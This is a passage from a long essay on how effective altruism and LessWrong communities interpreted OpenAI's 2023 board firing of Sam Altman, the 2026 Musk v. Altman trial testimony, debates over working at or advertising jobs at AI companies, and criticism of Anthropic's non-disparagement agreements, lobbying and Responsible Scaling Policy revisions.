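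The directors also gave nobody a good reason to stay. Murati, their first choice as temporary chief executive, testified in May 2026 that she had pressed them for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the same court that he "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candour. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that he called the dismissal "amateur city". A LessWrong commenter compared the directors to someone who sets off a building's sprinklers and refuses to say where the fire was, and said people will want to take the switch away from that person even if there was a fire.

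Forum members never agreed on why the board stayed silent. Some blamed lawyers, who tend to advise clients to say nothing. Others suspected the four directors had different motives and couldn't agree on a story. Sutskever's deposition suggests another possibility. He had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman, and he said most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Publishing the evidence would have exposed her as a source just after the board had put her in charge.

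### The fight over Toner's seat

The board rushed to dismiss Altman partly because he had been trying to remove Toner. In October 2023 she had co-written an academic paper that praised Anthropic's caution and seemed to criticise OpenAI for adding to the hype about AI. Altman confronted her, and she apologised to the board for not foreseeing how people would read it. He then approached other directors about replacing her. According to the New Yorker, some of them compared their accounts and concluded that he had falsely portrayed them as wanting her gone. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate anyone. Sutskever, however, testified that he had found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported asking her to leave.

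The board had been unable to agree on new members for months. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were on one side, and Altman, Brockman and apparently Sutskever were on the other. If Toner had left and Sutskever had stayed loyal, Altman would have had three of the five remaining votes and could have filled the empty seats with people he trusted. Once Sutskever changed sides, four of the six members could dismiss Altman. Sutskever had been considering this for at least a year, but it became feasible only when several directors left and the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

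On LessWrong, one reader asked why the four had hurried, since they already had enough votes to protect Toner. Another answered that forcing a vote would have turned a disagreement between colleagues into open conflict, which Altman would probably have won. Sutskever, who had a similar fear, said he did not show Altman the memo because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear.

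This explains why the board kept its plan secret before the dismissal, but not why it stayed silent afterwards, when Altman already knew. The four directors might also have used their majority to appoint a few experienced directors first, which would have made them less dependent on Sutskever but would probably have warned Altman.

### Four explanations on the forums

Many members thought the directors had been right to act but had handled it badly. One argued on the EA Forum that a chief executive shouldn't control the board that supervises him, and that the directors had therefore been doing their job. A commenter in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, one of the first threads, couldn't understand how the directors had defeated themselves so completely and blamed inexperience.

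Other members were more worried about the damage to EA, which people on Twitter blamed immediately. One Forum user announced the settlement with a post saying that "EAs" were off the board, and others complained that this sounded tribal when nobody knew what had happened. The user changed the post's title after learning that Larry Summers, one of the new directors, agreed with some EA arguments. A few months later, another member said the affair hadn't been an attempted EA coup and complained that many people already believed it had. *Is effective altruism really to blame for the OpenAI debacle* examined a related accusation, that effective altruists have a "strange detachment from practical expertise".

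Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued at the time that the dismissal was mostly about ordinary business problems such as lying and bad management. He repeated this two years later, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI*. Shear's statement that the board hadn't acted over any specific disagreement about safety seemed to support him. But some LessWrong readers noticed the word "specific", which Shear would hardly have needed if safety had played no part.

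The bleakest explanation was that the board had never had real control. One LessWrong commenter argued that a charter is worthless if directors lose their power as soon as they enforce it. The commenter thought it better for everyone to know this, because then at least the company can't cite the board's approval as proof that it is behaving well.

gwern offered a version of this that was kinder to the directors. People kept asking how effective altruists had let Altman take over OpenAI, but Altman had largely created OpenAI, so the real puzzle was how they had ever been able to dismiss him. gwern's answer was that he had given them the power. He had helped design a board that could fire him, taken no shares, and imposed terms on investors far stricter than those at other companies with a nonprofit owner, such as Mozilla and Hershey. The directors had good reason to trust a man who had gone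 to such trouble to restrain himself. Then OpenAI succeeded beyond anyone's expectations, and he changed his mind.

Ryan Carey, another forum member, thought this gave Altman too much credit. He argued that Altman had never knowingly given near-majority control to people who feared an AI catastrophe, and that they came close to a majority only because two or three other board members left and Sutskever changed sides. A user called Linch replied that the members who left might not have supported Altman either, and thought it more likely than not that at least one of Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis would have opposed removing Toner.

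The directors had enough power to bargain over the terms of their departure, so the idea that their control was never real goes too far in that respect. They got Altman and Brockman to return without their board seats, and Altman to accept an outside investigation. Still, the charter had promised them much more power.

### What reporters and lawyers found

By early December 2023, news reports had undermined the simplest story of the board's incompetence. The Washington Post reported that a small number of senior leaders had come to the board that autumn with complaints about Altman, including that he was psychologically abusive and created chaos. TIME reported that the directors had expected pressure from investors and the press but had misjudged how the staff would react, partly because those senior leaders had led them to expect support. The directors had more to go on than an academic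 theory about AI risk, but they still made a serious mistake, since executives who complain in private may not be willing to lead a revolt.

Reporting in the Wall Street Journal complicated the story of an EA coup. About two days before the dismissal, Sutskever saw OpenAI executives discussing Toner in a Slack channel. They thought the company needed to shed its EA associations, especially after Bankman-Fried's conviction earlier that month. One worried that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". So some of Altman's colleagues already wanted effective altruists off the board before any effective altruist voted to dismiss him. FTX's collapse had made Toner's EA background a liability and given Altman's allies another reason to push her out.

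These reports contributed most to the view that the dispute was about honesty. They also showed that the directors' fear of losing control had some basis.

WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024, after going through 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews. Bret Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board when Altman returned, oversaw the review. OpenAI published only a summary. According to the summary, the lawyers faulted the old board for acting in a rush, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

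That wording doesn't rule out that the directors were right, since a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct doesn't mandate removal. A critic on LessWrong complained that WilmerHale had looked only at the events around the dismissal. The critic had also heard that the investigators didn't promise witnesses confidentiality. If so, employees had good reason to be careful about what they said, since Altman was again their boss. Sutskever later said that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he had been too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

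The review therefore strengthened the criticism that the board had followed bad procedure, which even sympathetic readers had already accepted, but it changed few minds about Altman. OpenAI treated it as a vindication and gave him back his board seat. The critic on LessWrong had predicted that the company would publish only a summary that cleared him.

### The directors' accounts

Toner gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024, six months after losing her seat. *Helen Toner ex-OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT* quotes her as saying that for years Altman had made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events and in some cases lying outright. She said the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he regularly claimed to have no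 financial interest in the company. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

People had demanded such examples in November, and the ones given vary in strength. OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a modest research preview, so Altman may not have realised that the launch was worth mentioning to the board. He said that putting the fund in his name had saved paperwork and that he had forgotten to transfer it. The claim about safety processes is the most serious, because directors can't do the job the nonprofit existed for if they get false information about those processes.

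Toner's account supports Mowshowitz's view of what caused the dismissal, but not the idea that candour had little to do with AI risk. Altman's candour would matter to safety if the directors expected to one day make decisions about dangerous systems using information from him, even without believing that OpenAI was about to build something catastrophic. McCauley later testified to a similar concern, saying that the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

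Also in May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments need to regulate them. This strongly supported the view that formal control had failed, because both had held that control as directors. They also had an interest in blaming the structure, which was less embarrassing for them than admitting they had executed a plan badly. But it may be true both that the structure could not have worked and that the plan was badly executed, since the structure required a board to be far better prepared than most boards ever have to be.

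### Sutskever's deposition

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI forced Sutskever to testify in October 2025. He confirmed that in his memo he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He also confirmed that he had wanted the board to dismiss Altman. Mowshowitz quoted a reader of the testimony who concluded that Sutskever and Murati had led the effort to remove Altman and that EA had somehow become the scapegoat.

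The deposition did more harm to the idea that the board had been well prepared. OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo and asked where each accusation came from. One was that Altman had lost his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. He hadn't asked Lightcap about it or spoken to several other people named in the memo as witnesses, and said it hadn't occurred to him. As far as he knew, no other director had spoken to them either, although the memo had recommended talking to some of them.

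The accusation most relevant to AI safety had the same weakness. The memo said Altman had lied to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought the model GPT-4 Turbo had to go through the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever hadn't checked with Kwon and didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He told the lawyer questioning him that he hadn't since learned anything that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

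The accusations may still be true. Murati was in a good position to know how Altman treated her, and the memo included her screenshots. But a dossier from one main source was weak grounds for a sudden dismissal, especially when that source might withdraw her support. Sutskever described the process as rushed and the board as inexperienced "in board matters". He hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. That mistake is hard to excuse in a co-founder who had worked with them for eight years, and it has nothing to do with EA.

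Sutskever's testimony also gave people who believe the dismissal was an EA coup their best evidence so far. On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors and Anthropic's leaders discussed merging the two companies and having Anthropic's people run the merged company. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He didn't know which side had approached the other. OpenAI's lawyer also questioned him about Toner's ties to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic.

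Toner disputes Sutskever's account of the merger talks, and Mowshowitz finds her highly credible. The talks did take place, as Sutskever confirmed again at the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). They began only after the dismissal, were very brief, and ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. There is no sign that the directors removed Altman in order to merge. But talking to Anthropic, of all companies, was likely to make it harder to persuade OpenAI's staff that this was not a takeover by effective altruists.

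### The 2026 trial

By the time the case reached a jury in Oakland, reporters had obtained some of the underlying documents. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarised an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had left OpenAI almost three years before the board acted, so complaints about Altman's honesty began before the fight over Toner's seat. However, Sutskever and Amodei now both run companies that compete with OpenAI.

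In court, former colleagues with quite different interests described Altman in similar terms.

| Witness | Complaint about Altman | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Lied repeatedly and set executives against one another | Relied mostly on Murati's evidence, and later supported Altman's return |
| Mira Murati | Told different people opposite things and undermined her | Wanted him to remain chief executive |
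| Helen Toner | Showed a pattern of dishonesty and resisted oversight | He had tried to remove her from the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Resisted oversight, lied and caused repeated crises | Lost her own seat when he returned |
| Shivon Zilis | Released ChatGPT without telling the board | Works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him |

Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. Her account fits a slow loss of trust better than the one terrible secret that many people online had imagined in 2023. She also said that she "was used to the board not being" informed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. Zilis's testimony that she had raised worries about Altman a couple of times partly supports Linch's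 guess that some of the directors who had left shared these concerns.

Altman denied that he was dishonest. He told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings", that he had not tried to deceive the board, and that the directors had handled his removal badly, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Murati's testimony helps him a little, because she thought he created chaos but still seems to have judged that losing him would endanger the company more than keeping him. Sutskever testified that he had come to support Altman's return for the same reason, to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and ABC7 News quoted him as saying that its mission "is larger than the structure".

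McCauley also said that after the dismissal, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Her account is second-hand, but it shows the board's disadvantage that weekend, when Altman's side had a simple explanation ready and the board had only one sentence about candour. Mowshowitz considers blaming EA and the AI safety movement a brilliant move, because it drew attention away from the complaints about Altman and justified removing the people who might have opposed him.

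The jury settled none of this because it never reached the merits of Musk's claims, as Daily Sabah explained in *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. It found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, had told the jurors that a nonprofit board shouldn't tolerate a chief executive who gives it incomplete or unreliable information. But Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, and his answer assumed their allegations were true.

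The trial nevertheless made the four explanations easier to rank. Several witnesses with little else in common testified that the dispute was about candour. The charge of ineptitude has support from WilmerHale, Nadella and Sutskever himself. The story of an EA coup is wrong about who started the dismissal, though it was right that the directors' backgrounds would lose them support. People who accept the same testimony still disagree about whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, because they differ on how much dishonesty a company should tolerate from a successful leader. Mowshowitz, for example, thinks Altman has a severe problem with lying but still prefers him to a typical replacement.

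The board's defeat may also have weakened safety oversight at OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, testified that the new directors lacked the kind of safety experience their predecessors had. By the end of 2024 the company had dissolved both her team, which prepared for artificial general intelligence, and the team responsible for keeping very capable AI under human control. Commercial pressure might have ended both teams anyway, but the directors most likely to object had gone. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial* reports that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about making Nadella's approval of their successors a condition of his return.

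### Play politics better, or speak openly?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong writer, made the most direct attempt to draw a lesson, about ten days after Altman's return. He wrote in Salter's thread that EA had "tried to 'play politics'" with Altman and OpenAI by backing him with money and credibility in exchange for a board seat, without strong grounds for trusting him. He added that effective altruists had generally refrained from criticising Altman, and Toner had apologised for a mild criticism in an academic paper, but the board had then fired him without warning. Wei Dai didn't know whether effective altruists should play politics better, play politics less and act more on principle, or do some of each. He also considered the possibility that they had started from a weak position and handled it reasonably well.

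gwern agreed that the hand was weak and thought the directors could have done little. Readers preferred this answer, giving it 117 karma to Wei Dai's 17, perhaps partly because it excused people they liked. Wei Dai thanked gwern for the history but replied with a list of things the directors could have tried. They could have asked themselves why Altman had given them power and whether his reasons still held. They could have watched him more closely, found advisers who understood corporate fights, and prepared for one. If he had created the board because he didn't trust his future self, they could have asked him to say so publicly, so that people would understand if they ever had to remove him.

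Later evidence favours Wei Dai on this point. The directors could have avoided much of what went wrong without any special gift for intrigue. They could have spoken to the witnesses cited in their own memo, made sure that Murati would defend the decision in public, and prepared an explanation for the staff and Microsoft. Any lawyer who handles the removal of chief executives would have advised these steps. If they count as politics, the community should clearly have been better at politics.

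A more ambitious version of the lesson, that the movement needs more cunning allies, is riskier. One LessWrong reader complained that effective altruists kept congratulating themselves on having a competent mafioso on their side, then finding out that he wasn't. Seeking such allies in response to the OpenAI defeat would repeat the mistake that some members made with Bankman-Fried, and it would make it harder for the movement to object to manipulation by others.

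The case for speaking openly rests mainly on the five days of silence. Mowshowitz believes that if the board, Murati and Sutskever had explained themselves from the start and handled the rest well, the dismissal would have worked and Murati could have become permanent chief executive. A LessWrong commenter noticed that opinion on technology sites shifted towards the board whenever a plausible account of its reasons came out. Murati, Shear and Nadella all asked for reasons, and each could have slowed the revolt.

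Mowshowitz is probably too confident. Employees would still have had millions of dollars at stake, and Altman would have disputed every example. A public fight over the memo would soon have revealed how much of it the board hadn't checked. Altman kept his job when Toner did give examples in 2024, but by then he had beaten the board and a law firm had reviewed his conduct, so her interview is weak evidence of what the same examples might have achieved on the first weekend. Openness would have improved the board's chances, though nobody can say by how much.

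The two lessons conflict less when applied to the five days of the crisis than to the years before it. During the crisis, telling the staff the truth was also the best political move. In the years before, the community had to choose between staying on good terms with OpenAI and criticising it, and Wei Dai thought it had given up too much criticism for too little control. He suggested that EA could have either refused to back Altman and pressed for regulation from outside, or backed him on the public condition that its members, including those on the board, remained free to criticise the company, and then criticised it.

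Altman might have refused such a condition, leaving the community without a seat. But the seat gave the community less independence than it appeared to, since its holder had to apologise for an academic paper. Wei Dai also wanted OpenAI to let current and former employees criticise it, so that the public would have known why Amodei and his colleagues left to start Anthropic. If the staff had heard those complaints in 2021, the board's sentence about candour might have meant something to them in 2023.

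## Did the community loosen its ties to AI companies?

Wei Dai thought the community had held back too much criticism of OpenAI in exchange for too little control over it. Members became far more critical of OpenAI over the next three years. Fewer gave up on working inside AI companies altogether, and much of the argument therefore shifted to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded believing they could be more careful.

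### The case for working inside

The careers charity 80,000 Hours set out the case for working inside AI companies, and its own doubts, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024). It argued that people who want to make AI safe often do better work at these companies, where they can have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than elsewhere. Someone who writes safety rules there can talk to the people who have to follow them. A responsible company may also set an example for others. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for developing dangerous models, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year.

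80,000 Hours recommended jobs at AI companies that were aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment research and security. It advised readers to avoid most others, from fundraising to building bigger models, unless they were very sure the company was a force for good, because most jobs there mainly bring powerful AI closer. Even alignment research can do that. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, so it arguably sped up the whole field.

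80,000 Hours rejected the argument, made by some applicants, that taking a harmful job makes no difference because somebody else would take it. A company probably expects the person it hires to do the job better than the runner-up, and high salaries suggest that it can't easily find good people. The same reasoning favours taking a useful safety job, because a committed applicant is hard to replace there too.

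80,000 Hours also suggested that employees could become part of a company's conscience by complaining internally or even resigning. Two forum members who had tried something similar in other industries warned that this is hard. One had reported a bullying manager at News Corporation when he was 23. The company fired her, but he found the experience so hard that he quit immediately afterwards. The other had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute and then found promotions and good reviews harder to get.

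Critics think AI companies are more likely to change their employees than to be changed by them. Colleagues make the company's view of the risks feel normal, and shares that vest over several years make it expensive to leave. Some people whom 80,000 Hours consulted advised against working at the companies for that reason, though 80,000 Hours itself doubted that many employees would completely reverse their views. The companies may also influence people who don't work for them. In *Akash's Shortform*, Akash recalled that he became better at criticising the companies after spending time in London and Washington, where fewer people had close ties to them. He admitted that someone who moved in the other direction might have had the same feeling in reverse.

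Habryka thought the wish to keep the companies friendly had silenced the field more widely. He said so in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a dialogue with OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington and become more sympathetic to people working with government. He recalled that for about five years, people in AI governance had been the loudest in urging others not to discuss extinction in public or talk to the press. He believed that after FTX collapsed, people stopped listening to them and began to issue public warnings, such as the Future of Life Institute's open letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. He guessed that these warnings could have come at least a year earlier.

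Habryka also suggested that nobody would have taken such warnings seriously before ChatGPT, and OliviaJ found this rival explanation plausible. We can't tell from the timing which explanation is right, because FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month.

Habryka had better evidence that people suppressed criticism to preserve good relations. One of the requests he had received to delete posts or comments came from someone at Conjecture, an AI safety company, who said that public criticism of OpenAI made diplomacy with it harder. LessWrong's moderators refused. Conjecture later accused much of the field of lying about its beliefs, which Habryka found hard to take. OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, had heard the company describe the request somewhat differently.

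### Members turn against OpenAI

Soon after Altman's return in November 2023, an EA Forum member argued that the community had been too friendly with OpenAI. In the member's view, it had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade ingratiating itself with the company in the belief that board seats would bring influence, and the bet had failed badly. The member wanted "measured" pushback of the kind that other civil society groups use, including an open letter about Altman's conduct, a detailed investigation of the allegations against him, and pressure from government. The member also planned a gentle but probing conversation with every friend who had signed the OpenAI staff's letter, and compared these friends to oil company employees who demand the removal of an environmental board without asking why it acted.

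One reply warned that Altman was a very experienced political player who had just beaten two senior effective altruists, and that some of these measures were aggressive even though the post described them gently. Someone else answered that the directors had lost a fight inside OpenAI, where employees and Microsoft had strong financial reasons to oppose them. A public campaign might do better, because politicians answer to a public that increasingly favoured regulation. The board's defeat is therefore not proof that all pressure fails.

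The board crisis was only one reason for the call for openness. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* came out the same month as the crisis but never mentioned it. Habryka's main example was FTX. He argued that because effective altruists had been involved in one of the biggest frauds in decades, the public had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. He had heard that some people in Washington recruited fellow effective altruists for important policy jobs, asked them to keep their connections quiet and punished those who talked. He feared that the public would eventually discover this and respond with something like McCarthyism.

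OliviaJ had more sympathy for people who kept their affiliations private, because journalists often mentioned FTX without mentioning anything good that effective altruists had done. But a few governance workers had asked her to play down their friendship if anyone asked, so telling the truth would have made her look disloyal. As a compromise, she decided that people may distance themselves from EA, but they should answer honestly when asked and shouldn't expect others to cover for them.

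OpenAI's conduct then changed more minds than any forum post. In the spring of 2024, several senior members of its superalignment team resigned, complaining of too little support. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and it had reportedly never received the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised it. OpenAI dissolved the team. In May it emerged that OpenAI had used financial incentives to make departing employees sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or even admitting that the agreements existed. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry.

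A large group of safety researchers left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021, many of them to found Anthropic, and said little against OpenAI. Outsiders could reasonably have taken their silence as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong. Once the agreements became known, that silence was much weaker evidence, because people with serious complaints might have signed away the right to voice them.

80,000 Hours revised its advice on working at AI companies. *Should you work at a leading AI lab* (2023) had described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as all seeming "reasonably inclined towards safety". In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite it, and the overall recommendation in the new version was "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours wrote that the board crisis cast doubt on whether OpenAI's leaders or structure would reliably put safety first, and that the company had invested less in safety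 than its public statements implied.

### Should 80,000 Hours advertise jobs at OpenAI?

80,000 Hours still listed OpenAI vacancies on its job board, which many members used. Raemon (2024) asked it to stop in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. He didn't object to an article weighing the arguments, and he accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI. But he thought doing good there would take unusual skills, including the ability to keep one's own judgement while getting on with the company's leaders, and that a job advertisement would send people who lacked them. He argued that OpenAI no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt and should have to prove that safety-minded people could achieve something there. A new safety team or an apology from Altman wouldn't be enough, though Altman's departure would make him reconsider. He thought the case against listing Anthropic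 was less clear.

Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise work on existential safety. He kept some of the listings anyway, because the board was meant to help people find useful work, not to endorse employers. He had already cut them to information security and direct safety roles, a small share of what OpenAI advertised, and each linked to the article on working at AI companies.

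Raemon's best reply was that a job labeled as alignment might not be alignment work. He guessed there was a 60 percent chance that one advertised alignment job was really about making OpenAI's products more capable. Barnes judged such jobs mainly by OpenAI's description of the team, which he didn't expect to be an outright lie. He would change his mind if the team's published research didn't match it. Raemon thought this put too much trust in a company that had already misled people. He also thought the researchers might be deceiving themselves or be wrong about what would help.

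Another commenter questioned whether advertising even a good job at OpenAI would help. OpenAI was the most famous AI company in the world, the commenter argued, and anyone who needed 80,000 Hours to tell them about it was unlikely to make an important contribution. The listing would therefore mostly reassure people who had doubts about applying. A defender of the listings answered that OpenAI would fill the post regardless, and that it would be better to have someone who cared about safety. Both points have some force, but the first underrates the value of a curated list. Even people who know OpenAI well may not know which few of its many vacancies involve serious safety work, though the list helps them only if Barnes can identify those jobs.

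Many readers also doubted that a disclaimer could work. One member couldn't find the disclaimer. Another, in the LessWrong thread on *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, called it irresponsible to send people to OpenAI without warning them how it had treated its staff. Someone who recruited newcomers to AI safety considered telling them not to trust 80,000 Hours until it added proper warnings. Concerns about the listings weren't new. One critic had sent his to 80,000 Hours privately nine months before publishing them in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*.

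Barnes rewrote the disclaimers to sound less like an endorsement but did not meet Raemon's demand to remove OpenAI. However, 80,000 Hours had already dropped much of what Raemon objected to. Neither Barnes nor Raemon argued that OpenAI deserved the trust it had in 2023.

### Anthropic and effective altruism

Anthropic was harder for the community to judge because so many members worked there, invested in it or had friends on its staff. When Wired asked Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, about effective altruism in 2025, she said she was no expert on it, didn't identify with the term and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism wasn't a theme of the organisation.

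A forum member called this dishonest and listed the connections. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Askell were among the first 70 people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried had all invested early. Zach Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, was one of the three members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its mission. The other two had led charities with close ties to EA's global health work. The member didn't mind if Anthropic's leaders no longer called themselves effective altruists, but trusted them less for being evasive about something anyone could check.

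An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist replied that the quotations were misleading, since the company was far more influenced by EA than almost any other large business. But the employee thought journalists could make anyone look bad by quoting selectively, and pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also came from effective altruists. West was more worried about fairness. He argued that if companies take staff and money from the community and never acknowledge it, other people won't see why the community needs support.

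Commenters in the thread then debated how much privacy Amodei deserved. One critic quoted a 2017 page about her wedding to Karnofsky, where the couple described themselves as excited about effective altruism. West thought this was a low blow, and said that several people he had wanted to hire for leadership positions had refused because they didn't want their personal lives discussed on the forum. Others replied that people building technology that might transform the world should expect more scrutiny than ordinary colleagues.

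Under OliviaJ's standard, Amodei was free to distance herself from EA but not to play down the connection when asked directly. Many ordinary members had also become less willing to associate themselves with EA in public after FTX.

### What had Anthropic promised?

Late in 2025, another forum member published a much longer critique, arguing that Anthropic would remain untrustworthy unless its governance changed. The most serious charge was that its leaders had let people believe they would never advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Moskovitz had believed this after a conversation with Dario Amodei. So had gwern, who remembered Amodei saying in October 2022 that Anthropic would build models as good as any but release only its second-best. According to the critic, Nishad Singh of FTX had the same impression. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company described as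 better than any model then available.

Employees told one LessWrong writer that this had been a general priority at the time and never an explicit commitment. The writer thought Moskovitz and gwern might have read too much into Amodei's words, or Amodei might have communicated poorly, changed his mind or lied. The writer found even poor communication troubling in someone raising enormous sums to build dangerous technology. Three people had similar memories, which makes a simple mishearing less likely. But they were recalling private conversations, and Amodei's public statement in 2022 was weaker. He said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models much bigger than other companies', which left room to release a slightly better one.

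Anthropic had also asked some departing employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. It addressed the problem only in July 2024, about two months after the OpenAI scandal, when Habryka revealed that he knew of such agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that the company had used them in narrow cases and was removing them because they conflicted with its mission. He said anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. Habryka called this description a straightforward lie, because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade signers from mentioning them. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had signed one, confirmed that his had been explicit and that Anthropic had since released him from it. His first-hand account supports the critics and makes Anthropic's explanation look poor.

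The critic's account of Anthropic's lobbying is more mixed. SB 1047, a bill California considered in 2024, would have required developers of the most advanced models to write and follow safety plans. Anthropic opposed letting the state sue unless a disaster had happened or was imminent, and opposed creating a new agency to set standards. It argued that nobody yet knew what good practice was, and that it had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy. The critic answered that the law punishes reckless driving even when nobody gets hurt.

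By the critic's count, Anthropic asked for nine amendments, and the legislature granted five in full and three in part and rejected one. Anthropic then sent the governor a mildly favourable letter that did not formally support the bill. The critic saw this as a way to tell employees one thing and investors another. Anyone can check the letters, but the claim that Anthropic secretly tried to kill the bill rests largely on unnamed sources. The critic also conceded that most of Anthropic's competitors had behaved worse.

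The critic doubted that directors appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could dismiss Amodei, because that might depend on an agreement with investors that Anthropic hasn't published. If they can't, they have less formal power than OpenAI's directors had in 2023. But OpenAI's directors had that power and still failed to keep Sam Altman out, so publishing the agreement wouldn't fully establish whether Anthropic's directors could replace Amodei. Anthropic's staff would also have to be willing to work for his successor.

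### The pledge to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy was supposed to reduce the need to trust Anthropic, because it stated in advance what the company would do as its models became more dangerous. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), the original policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Under that policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

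According to the late-2025 critique, Anthropic was already weakening these commitments, sometimes without telling anyone. The table also includes the change Anthropic made a few months later.

| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promised to pause if protections fell behind, to manage its finances so that it could afford to, and to define tests for each danger level before training models at the level below |
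| 2.0 | October 2024 | It dropped the promises about finances and about defining the next tests, without announcing either |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | It acknowledged in a list of changes that it no longer promised to define the next tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | A week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the protection required against employees who might steal a model |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | It dropped the pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did |

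Anthropic (2026) announced the last of these versions openly, calling the policy a voluntary framework that it was revising after more than two years of experience. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports, outside review and a published plan for improving safety, and has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the company's main reason, that if careful developers stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

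Karnofsky, who had argued for the change from inside Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core aim of such policies, although many people had assumed it was. He had hoped that if governments became serious about AI risk, they would treat companies' voluntary rules as a minimum for regulation, and that if they didn't, the rules would be better than nothing. He had also wanted companies to agree on which capabilities were dangerous and what to do about them. Some of this has happened; according to GovAI, these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

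This defence persuaded some readers that Karnofsky had been consistent, but not that Anthropic had. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that in almost every conversation about the company's vague early promises, its employees had contrasted them with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold Anthropic to. The commenter exempted Karnofsky from this criticism, saying his own statements had been clear. Another commenter objected to exempting him, because he had written a report recommending "if-then commitments", in which a company promises in advance to take particular steps if its models become dangerous.

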